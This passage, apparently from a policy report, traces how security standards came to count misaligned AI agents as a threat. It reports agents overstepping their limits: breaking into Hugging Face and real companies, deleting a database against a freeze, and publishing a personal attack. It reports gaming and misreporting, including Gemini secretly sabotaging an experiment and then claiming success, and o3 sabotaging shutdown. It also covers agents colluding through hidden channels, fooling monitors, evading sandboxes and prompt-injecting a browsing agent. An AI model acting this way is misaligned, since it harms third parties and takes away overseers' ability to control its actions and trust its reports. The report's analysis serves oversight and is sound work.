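Researchers have since found other kinds of misconduct. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, assigned models to a fictional research project whose managers had approved an experiment the agent objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted the change only when a colleague asked direct questions.

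Ten of the other 11 models hid nothing in 200 runs, but several interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs. Open interference is at level 4 on the threat-source scale, and hidden interference is at level 5. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because the researchers were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

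In another of their scenarios, a company founder wants to mislead investors about a final payout. GPT-5.5 sent the misleading notices as asked in one run, but in another it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop acting. Only the warning would count as "uninstructed" under the US agencies' October definition, though many people would consider it the better act.

Lynch and colleagues could also cite a case outside the laboratory. After a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code from an autonomous OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed.

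Security researchers were already comparing agents to insiders before the break-ins of summer 2026. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, published in April 2026, uses "agentic insider threat" for an alignment failure with no outside adversary, and argues that catalogues organised by type of attack misclassify it. It also claims that no test before deployment can detect an agent that poses this threat, but this is true only because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves well in tests. Many agents in the Anthropic studies misbehaved in tests, so testing is still worthwhile.

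### Replit and Hugging Face

Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an application in July 2025 and had told it to change nothing. Fortune reports that after the deletion, the agent admitted running commands without authorisation. It also told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes.

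Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Replit treated the incident as a containment error. The repair was sensible because it protects live data whatever the agent does, but it did not explain why the agent had ignored the freeze.

The intrusion into Hugging Face a year later was far larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which agents had to find a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to talk to one another, but they obtained both. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were among those 198.

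Agents that were stuck began to look for answers on other companies' systems. They got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. Some copied private test material into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

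Most of the agents already had the correct flag. They continued the intrusion for days because they had wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The extra work did not raise their scores. This is specification gaming, since the agents were trying to satisfy a scoring rule, and it shows that such behaviour can do serious damage even when the agent is mistaken about the rule.

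Some agents saw the messages, described the activity as unethical and left. One hesitated because it had no authorisation to attack Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". It is unclear whether that agent's action was "uninstructed" in the US agencies' sense, because the order came from neither the operator nor an outside attacker. It is probably best to treat the group as the source, since the agencies' definition allows for more than one agent.

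OpenAI called the incident misalignment and a failure of safeguards. It identified four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It also admitted it had not applied the protections it uses in its products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions made attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

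People also missed warnings. A team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that three models broke into the systems of three organisations. Each model had to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

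- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It reached several hundred rows of live data and continued even after writing in its reasoning that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, one of them belonging to a security company whose infrastructure the model then entered.
- An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

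The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to an operational security failure and two alignment problems. In September, Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned because they had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish their task.

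The change was based on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its own record and made it clearer each time that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic regretted having used its models' writing to make strong claims in July about what they believed. Some incidents sorted by cause will probably be reclassified after closer study.

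A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real systems were involved. This supports the US agencies' advice not to rely on AI alone for monitoring. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task, so the incidents are at level 4 by its account.

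In a related case, Britain's AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests of Mythos 5, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Meta said that Irregular, the outside company running its test, had given a model internet access through a misconfiguration. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also cites a report that the model altered that company's internal systems. Irregular denied that the model had escaped from its sandbox and said the cause was the problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

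Google's cases happened in May 2026, but the company confirmed them only on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company's software but broke into the systems of three real companies instead. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model stopped once it recognised that it had reached real companies. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Google's Heather Adkins as saying that the model thought the sites "were part of the test". Google, like Meta, attributes its cases to a containment error.

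Irregular supplied the test environment for all the cases that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed this way. The cases are weak evidence of how often containment fails across the industry, because one company's mistake accounts for all of them. They are better evidence about the models, because systems from three developers encountered much the same gap in containment and all of them attacked real targets.

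### The pauses and the October report

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that, after the Hugging Face incident, it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It used the pause to strengthen its research systems and moved staff to security and alignment work. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed the episode in which an agent in training gained limited internet access, so the immediate problem was containment.

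Anthropic took similar steps. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that staff who were moved to security work had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Anthropic also introduced a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. The program blocks an attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

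On 9 October Anthropic reported a batch of lesser incidents, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four groups. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

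On the sensitive form, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote to the police on 18 July that it might have information about the case and left the name and contact fields empty. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, almost three months later.

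Anthropic called these "unintended model actions" and judged them much less severe than the earlier break-ins in both alignment and security terms. The label suits the police tip, because the model did roughly what its instructions asked, and whoever wrote them had apparently not considered that a random page might belong to a homicide unit. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless responded by cutting off live web access for internal evaluations.

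### Which revisions give an incident as their reason?

An incident can influence a document only if it is known when the document is written. Anthropic's earliest known break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, the same month NIST asked the public about uncompromised models, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The table therefore notes when an event became public if that was much later than the event itself.

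| Date | Experiment or incident | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | OWASP lists misaligned and deceptive behaviour; Google DeepMind adds deceptive alignment |
| June and July 2025 | *Agentic Misalignment*, then the Replit deletion | The EU code counts models among insider threats |
| December 2025 | | OWASP's agentic Top 10 includes rogue agents |
| January 2026 | Break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 (public in September) | NIST's request mentions uncompromised models |
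| April and May 2026 | PocketOS deletion; break-ins by Gemini (public in September) | Five Eyes guidance warns of specification gaming and deception |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face intrusion; Anthropic's first disclosure | |
| August 2026 | Disclosures by AISI and Meta | OpenAI starts to rewrite its framework; NCSC issues interim advice |
| September 2026 | Google's disclosure; OpenAI's second pause | Cisco adds a class for autonomy failures |
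| October 2026 | Anthropic's report of lesser incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA define the SI control incident |

The evidence that incidents drove the revisions is strongest for the documents of August and October 2026. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for rewriting its framework, and NCSC gave recent unsanctioned activity as a reason for its advice. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote, in a passage that Johnson quotes, that the summer's incidents "introduce novel considerations for incident prevention, response, and reporting".

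The content of the October practices also strongly suggests that the agencies had the summer's incidents in mind. They tell testers to look for hidden places where agents could leave one another notes, as OpenAI's agents had done. They also ask for channels through which outsiders can report an incident, and several victims that summer had learned of their incidents from the developer. Anthropic's report of 9 October probably came too late to have much influence, since the practices appeared only a week later.

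The idea behind the October definition dates back at least to January, when NIST described models that threaten security without an attacker. NIST did not cite Replit or *Agentic Misalignment*. The summer's break-ins can explain why the agencies wrote detailed controls in October, and perhaps why they did it so quickly, but not why they first thought of the model as a source of harm.

Similarly, OWASP had named rogue agents as a threat five months before the Replit deletion, so the incident wasn't what led OWASP to identify the threat. OWASP's leaders did use the deletion as their example for the rogue agents entry. It gave them a case that developers would recognise, and may have helped the entry get into the Top 10.

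The only evidence that an experiment influenced the EU code is timing and a shared comparison. The code's experts finished in July 2025, a few weeks after *Agentic Misalignment* compared models to insiders, and the code makes the same comparison. However, they had been drafting since the previous autumn, and a few weeks is very little time for a study to change a negotiated text. The comparison makes some influence plausible, but security specialists could easily have arrived at it themselves.

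Experiments probably had more influence on the Five Eyes guidance. It states that some AI systems *have shown* a capacity for strategic deception, and in May 2026 most of the public evidence for that came from laboratories. The break-ins that became public later looked rather different. Agents in *Agentic Misalignment* did harm to save themselves or protect a goal the company had dropped, while those at OpenAI and Anthropic did harm by trying too hard to finish the task they had. NIST's January example of specification gaming was closer to the summer's incidents than the blackmail in *Agentic Misalignment* was.

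Incidents alone do not seem to have been enough to change a standard. MITRE updated ATLAS a few months after the Replit deletion, and ETSI published its European standard that December, but both left out harm that begins with the model. NIST's draft taxonomy came after every incident in the table and still appears to deal only with attackers.

The record of incidents is also incomplete. Johnson reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Nearly all the known break-ins occurred while developers were testing models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards off, so they are most relevant to guidance for developers. The Replit and PocketOS deletions are more relevant to a business that only uses agents, because both agents were doing ordinary work for a paying customer.

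## Which institutions and incentives sped up or slowed the change?

Evidence of harm explains only part of the difference between the documents. NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026 still dealt with adversaries, even after that summer's break-ins by agents. The people and institutions behind the documents explain some of the rest, though it is easier to show that an institution had a motive than to show that the motive changed a text.

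### What security companies gain

Companies that sell agent security helped write OWASP's lists and MITRE's ATLAS. One of them, Zenity, contributed several techniques to the first ATLAS update of 2026, all of which begin with an attacker. In one, "AI Agent Clickbait", the attacker designs a web page to mislead an agent that browses. In Zenity's example, an agent researching suppliers reads a hidden instruction in a page, downloads a file and opens it with an internal tool.

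Security companies also have a commercial motive to add attacks to ATLAS. Zenity says buyers increasingly check whether a product's alerts correspond to ATLAS techniques, and calls this alignment "a procurement signal". A company can therefore help define a threat and then sell a product that detects it. This isn't evidence that Zenity kept anything out of the catalogue, and MITRE had limited ATLAS to adversaries years before Zenity's agent techniques were added.

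Whether a seller gains more from attacks than from misalignment depends on what it sells. A filter for hostile text is worth buying only if somebody might send hostile text. Software that records agents' actions or blocks their commands is useful against both hijacked and misaligned agents, so its seller gains from both threats. Zenity has an interest in both. It tells security leaders to ask what happens if an agent behaves "unexpectedly, or maliciously", and it contributed to the Agent Control Standard, which works the same way whatever causes the misbehaviour.

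Sellers also adapt when an official document names a new threat. After the US agencies published their October practices, Nozomi Networks, which monitors industrial networks, posted *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* (operational technology, the systems that run machinery). The post presents the company's own services, including asset inventory, anomaly detection and network visibility, as ways to follow the guidance. Because the post came after the guidance, it shows that sellers can profit when guidance covers misalignment, but not that they lobbied to include it.

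Commercial authorship probably explains why the documents describe attacks in so much detail, but it does not explain why some leave out misalignment. Many of the volunteers behind OWASP's agentic list also worked for security companies, and that list still reached level 5 on the threat-source scale.

### How long each document took

The dates only partly support the explanation that threat models are outdated because procedures are slow. The starting points in this table are not strictly comparable because publishers rarely announce when they begin work.

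| Document | Starting point | Publication | Time taken | Covers harm that starts with the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | OWASP's first threat document on agents, February 2025 | 9 December 2025 | 10 months | Yes |
| ETSI's EN 304 223 | British code of practice, 31 January 2025 | 8 December 2025 | 10 months | No |
| Joint US practices on control incidents | OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, 21 July 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 3 months | Yes |
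| NIST's taxonomy, third edition | Second edition, March 2025 | Draft on 9 November 2026 | 20 months to the draft | Apparently not |

OWASP's list and ETSI's European standard took about the same time to produce and came out a day apart, but OWASP's volunteers had more freedom to make changes because they were writing a new list. ETSI started from a text that the British government had already settled, and national standards bodies then had to approve the result. Adding a new threat source would have required all of them to agree again, which probably discouraged anyone from proposing one.

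Formal approval also kept the old text in use for longer. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223, so some countries may have made it their national standard after the summer's break-ins, by which time its description of threats was 20 months old.

NIST consults the public at several stages. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) allowed 60 days for replies to the January request on agents, and staff published their summary in May. NIST's report on the May workshop took almost another six months. Consultation makes a document more widely acceptable, but a draft may not cover events that happen during the comment period.

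The joint practices came out faster, at least if work on them began after the summer's disclosures. NIST, NSA and CISA labelled them version 1.0 and wrote that they expected new technical solutions to keep changing the details. Agencies can publish voluntary advice without settling every question first, which is presumably why these three could let each company decide what counts as a "significant" action.

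### The value of stable categories

People who use a catalogue every day have good reason to want it to stay the same. According to Zenity, experienced security teams link each ATLAS technique to the records that would reveal it, the controls that would limit it and the plan for responding to it. Some also measure their progress by the share of relevant techniques they monitor.

Suppose a bank monitors 45 of the 50 techniques that apply to it and reports 90 per cent coverage to its board. If MITRE added ten techniques for agents acting alone, and the bank monitored none of them, its coverage would fall to 75 per cent even though its defences had not changed. The new figure would be more accurate, but the bank would have to explain the drop to its board and could no longer compare the figure with last year's.

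*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), the Technology Policy Institute's review of the replies to NIST, argues that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". Courts may use a NIST standard to judge whether a company was negligent, government buyers may require it, and insurers may base their terms on it. A company that has built its compliance around one definition of an incident therefore has a financial reason to resist a different one.

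Many of the companies and trade groups that replied to NIST wanted continuity. BSA (2026), a trade group for software companies, asked the government to modernise traditional cybersecurity defences without replacing them. This preference may have delayed recognition of misalignment, but the evidence is only suggestive, because NIST said it left out failures without an attacker due to the scope of its taxonomy and did not cite users' convenience.

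Users of security standards seem to accept additions more easily than redefinitions. MITRE keeps adding techniques to ATLAS, and OWASP put rogue agents in a separate list instead of redefining excessive agency, so companies did not have to reclassify old records.

### From "safety" to "security" to "super intelligence"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. On 29 May, Axios reported that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). But the name that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), left out "safety". NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research.

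Critics of such changes could reasonably fear that a security institute would study hackers and neglect misaligned models or, conversely, that nothing had really changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Axios suggested that the centre's resources would be a better guide to the government's priorities than its name, and noted that the centre had narrowly escaped major cuts.

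NIST had left misalignment out of its guidance while the institute still had "safety" in its name, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its reply to the January request. The American documents therefore do not show that dropping the word narrowed the subject. In April 2024, NIST's draft guide to the risks of generative AI listed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The final version in July dropped both and kept only problems in how people relate to AI, such as overreliance. In January 2025, the AI Safety Institute issued draft guidelines on misuse that excluded "accidental AI harms to public safety" in a footnote.

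A year later, in its January request, CAISI asked about uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. The new name may even have helped, because staff at a centre devoted to security who wanted to study misalignment had to explain how it could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, as CAISI did in the request. But companies had also begun giving agents much more access in the meantime, which would have been a good reason to ask the question under any name.

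The British government said the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's scope but kept misalignment within it. In 2026 the institute investigated what agents had done without permission in its own cyber tests, and it continued to test models jointly with the American centre through the name changes.

The mission statement of the American centre is narrower than its work. The centre's NIST home page, now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with systems from America's adversaries. The same page links to the centre's research on agents that cheat in evaluations, a form of specification gaming. A future director who wanted to end that research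 could cite the mission statement.

The centre got this third name after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST complied quickly. Its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new title and was last modified on 30 September. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that other agencies have been slower. AI developers typically use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

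The order changed the terms in NIST's draft taxonomy but not the attacker it describes. It may also make the October practices harder to understand. A company with an ordinary coding agent could assume that an "SI control incident" involves a far more powerful system and ignore the guidance. The trade press has avoided the term. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) instead uses "rogue AI agents", a phrase that readers will recognise but that OWASP, Google and the Five Eyes agencies each define differently.

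### The White House and Congress

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 influenced NIST's work. Raunak and Cihon opened the May 2026 workshop by quoting the plan's instruction to prepare for AI incidents, and NIST later described its report on the workshop as "motivated by federal directive". The plan justified this work by the possibility that "systems fail", which can happen without an attacker.

The plan gave people an occasion to discuss the limits of existing practice, though it did not tell NIST to treat a model as a threat source. The programme that NIST (2026) circulated included a keynote by Neil Thompson of MIT on where incident response practices might break down. In-Q-Tel presented a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents. The plan's influence on the workshop is therefore well documented, but we can only infer that it influenced the October definition.

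Congress has had its clearest effect through a 2014 law. Agencies cannot amend the law's definition of an incident, so they added a new term alongside it. Newer pressure from Congress is harder to link to any particular document. Chris Painter of METR testified about the monitoring of AI models in October 2026, but the agencies published their joint practices the same month and must have written most of them by then. Concern in Congress may have made them hurry, though the reason they gave was the incidents themselves.

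AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026, which was also too late to have shaped the October definition much. It could still affect how widely companies use the definition. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

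The October practices are an obvious source of criteria for auditors. If the minimum standards draw on them, an auditor could ask how a company detects actions that nobody instructed. Under standards based on older definitions, a company might pass by showing only that it keeps intruders out.

### What organisations told NIST

NIST's January request already included the idea that an uncompromised model may do harm, so the idea did not originate in the replies, but they do show who supported it. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, more than 80 organisations and individuals sent substantive replies, and the consensus was that indirect prompt injection was the greatest threat.

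Anthropic made the most detailed case for changing the definitions. It argued that NIST's guidance on securing AI covered outside attackers and people who misuse a system, and that these boundaries rested on "a threat model that does not include the agent itself". NIST's guide to incident response gives seven examples of an incident, and each begins with "an attacker". Anthropic's own examples involve no attacker and no malfunction:

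- A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either.
- An agent without access to email sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information.

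Anthropic objected that an agent in such cases arguably has lawful authority. The calendar message could still count as an incident under the 2014 definition, though, if a security policy prohibited the agent from contacting people. Anthropic asked NIST for a shared vocabulary instead of a rigid test, and the October definition comes close to providing that vocabulary.

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Microsoft also told NIST the existing definitions did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. When the agencies defined a control incident, they added a footnote comparing their definition with the statutory one. They may have been responding to Anthropic and Microsoft, but they credited neither company and could have noticed the problem themselves.

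Two nonprofit groups described misalignment in security terms. One was the Center for a New American Security. In its reply, *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) wrote that alignment failures "can produce compromised agents absent any outside influence". Most security documents use "compromised" only for the work of an attacker. The think tank also asked for a shared list of abnormal agent behaviours, modelled on ATT&CK, with agreed thresholds for raising an alert. Because this list would be based on what the agent does, it could include cases that MITRE's adversary-based catalogues leave out.

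The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, described a "synthetic insider threat" in its *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026). This is an agent that pursues its own aims using only access it legitimately has. It could gather data and passwords through many small, permitted steps without setting off an alarm. Mallah recommended treating this accumulation as a warning sign and advanced agents as untrusted until someone shows they can be trusted.

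In support, Mallah cited tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and wanted NIST to treat such behaviour as a baseline. The tests are good evidence that a model can resist shutdown, but they don't show how often agents do so in actual use. There is better support for Mallah's warning that guidelines written for current systems would be out of date by the time they took effect, which is roughly what happened with EN 304 223.

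Industry groups were more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, put "rogue action" first among its concerns, but it named prompt injection as a main cause and did not mention misalignment. Its statement may have been less direct than Anthropic's own because a joint statement has to satisfy every member.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, named prompt injection and misunderstandings between agents as threats. It dismissed recent headlines about AI consciousness and argued that agents match patterns "instead of having independent agency". Yet it accepted much of the remedy, recommending minimal permissions, human approval for consequential actions and controls that people can reverse, partly to limit "unintended outcomes". Those controls would have helped at PocketOS.

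TechNet (2026), which represents technology executives, also listed mostly attacks. But it described a novel risk from agents that do harm while staying within their permissions, and called their behaviour "well-functioning but misaligned". TechNet used this risk to argue for a common way of identifying agents, since investigators need to know which agent did something whether or not an attacker was involved. Several companies that replied to NIST hope to supply such identification, so on this subject, at least, commercial interest and concern about misalignment supported the same measure. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that the design NIST chooses could give its maker a lasting advantage, although they think no single company is strong enough to dictate the outcome.

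The October definition excludes incidents caused by prompt injection, even though most of the replies to NIST focused on it. The replies from Anthropic and the nonprofit groups may have helped with the wording, but the summer's break-ins probably influenced the agencies more than any reply did.

### Authors who worked on several documents

The same few people worked on many of the government texts. Maia Hamin and Peter Cihon both worked on the summary of replies to the January request. Hamin also co-authored the taxonomy's 2025 and 2026 editions, as did Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute. Cihon helped draw up the categories for the May workshop.

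Such overlaps make it easy for ideas to spread, but the 2026 draft of the taxonomy still appears to exclude failures without an attacker. Anthropic had complained about that exclusion in one of the replies Hamin worked on. The agencies did include such failures in the October practices, a new document with no earlier editions to match.

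## Should a security standard speak of a model's intent?

NIST, NSA and CISA left intent out of their definition of a control incident. Their term "uninstructed" means only that the agent was not told to do what it did. Others use stronger terms. The Five Eyes agencies warn of "strategic deception", and Townsend presented the October practices as advice on "rogue" agents. These terms suggest that an agent meant to do what it did, and whether that is true can depend on the sense of "intentional" being used.

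### Three senses of "intentional"

People usually call an act intentional if it has a conscious purpose. There is no accepted test for machine consciousness, and a security team doesn't need one to restore a deleted database.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, defined an intentional system less strictly, as one whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone playing chess against a computer does this when they assume that it wants to protect its queen. The definition "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires" (quoted in Coyne, 2023, *Intentional systems*).

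Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, fits the Hugging Face break-in well. Most of the agents kept going even though they already had the answers to their test. An observer could have predicted this by assuming that they wanted to satisfy the scoring program, but not by assuming that they only wanted the answers.

The stance is less reliable for language models than for people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A goal that predicts an agent's behavior in one task may therefore not predict it in the next.

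A third sense of intent concerns how conduct adapts. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, because he would not have lit the fire if the insurer had been going to pay anyway. The car's destruction was a side effect, even though he knew the fire would destroy it, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway.

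*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies this idea to a chatbot. A user reports a heart attack, and the model tells them to call an ambulance. If the model drops that advice when the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, it counts as having intended the user to call one.

A security team can also test for intent by blocking an action and watching what happens next. Unlike a failed disk, which stays failed, an agent that is refused access and looks for another password is pursuing a goal, whether or not it experiences anything. NIST's older risk manual calls this behavior threat shifting and attributes it only to adversaries, but it doesn't require hostility. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off because that would stop it from fetching coffee.

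Ward and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour matches its own reasons if it reliably finds the best action, even when conditions change. Real agents often fail to find the best action, so a test that checks whether an agent adapts can miss a goal the agent had.

A security standard needs only the second or third sense, and it should also cover harm that an agent did not intend. The PocketOS agent was trying to clear a credential problem. It would presumably have left the database alone if the problem had gone away, so the loss of customer data was a side effect, like Alice's car. The October definition covers that loss, but a rule limited to intended harm would not.

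Intent in the third sense still matters when a company chooses its response, because an agent working towards a goal may try another command after the first one fails.

### The case for treating the model as an adversary

The agents at OpenAI searched for gaps in the controls on them, which ordinary failures do not do. Green writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that they began probing for a way onto the internet around April 2026. OpenAI had left them a single network connection, through a program that supplied software packages, and by late May they had found a chain of previously unknown flaws in that program. Once inside Hugging Face, they used stolen credentials to search its internal messages for information about their own test and its grader.

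Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate, compared this to students who steal an answer key and then try to swap the surveillance footage that could expose them. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Cotra considers it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because the agents will be much more capable in six months. A barrier designed for today's agents may not hold later ones, whereas backups still protect against disk failure when the disks are newer.

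The virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates whatever runs inside it, is a common barrier that already looks weak. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot hold a model with strong hacking skills. Even a seemingly harmless feature, such as a display, gives the agent more to attack.

Engineers can plan for a hostile model without first proving that any model is hostile. In 2025, James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, software for isolating powerful models that they treat as potentially rogue. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) compares Guillotine's air gap, hardware enforcement and fail-safes to the containment structures of nuclear power plants.

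### What sampling can miss

An agent that behaves differently when watched also makes reliability figures misleading. Suppose two companies each have an agent that completes 100,000 runs a month, and monitors cover 99 per cent of those runs. At one company, the agent deletes the wrong file at random in 1 per cent of runs. At the other, the agent deletes files in every unmonitored run and no others. Each agent does harm in about 1,000 runs a month.

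| Runs a reviewer checks | Random fault | Harm only in unmonitored runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 monitored runs | About 3 harmful runs | None |
| All 99,000 monitored runs | About 990 | None |
| 300 drawn from all 100,000, using records the agent cannot detect | About 3 | About 3 |

With 300 monitored runs, the reviewer has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the random fault, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.95. The reviewer never catches the other agent, and checking more monitored runs only adds false confidence. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen runs contain no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. The rule fails for this agent because its monitored runs do not represent the rest. After 99,000 clean runs, the reviewer would put its failure rate below 1 in 33,000, when it is really 1 in 100.

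This example is a worst case, because the agent always recognises monitoring. If it mistook 1 monitored run in 100 for an unmonitored one, its misbehaviour would appear in the sample as often as the random fault. Claude Opus 4 would have been easy to catch in the *Agentic Misalignment* study, because it still used blackmail in some of the runs it described as tests.

The pattern could also have a more ordinary explanation. Perhaps all the unmonitored runs use an old server where the delete command works differently. The company could check by randomly switching the monitor on and off for the same tasks on the same machines, while keeping a separate record that the agent cannot detect.

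Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AISI argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, often lacks comparisons of this kind. They also object to the claim that models know when they are being tested. That claim rests partly on models' ability to tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations, but an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. This is a fair objection to the word "know", but the reviewer's figures are wrong whether the agent understands that it has a monitor or merely responds to one.

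### The case against

Many security specialists think that agents mostly misuse access that people gave them. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks. The experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) expect familiar security measures and policy choices to control most of the danger. On this view, least privilege is enough, and a company gains nothing by considering the agent's intent. SecureWorld's *AI Agents Don't Have to Follow Directions* likewise recommends enforcing rules on each action "regardless of intent".

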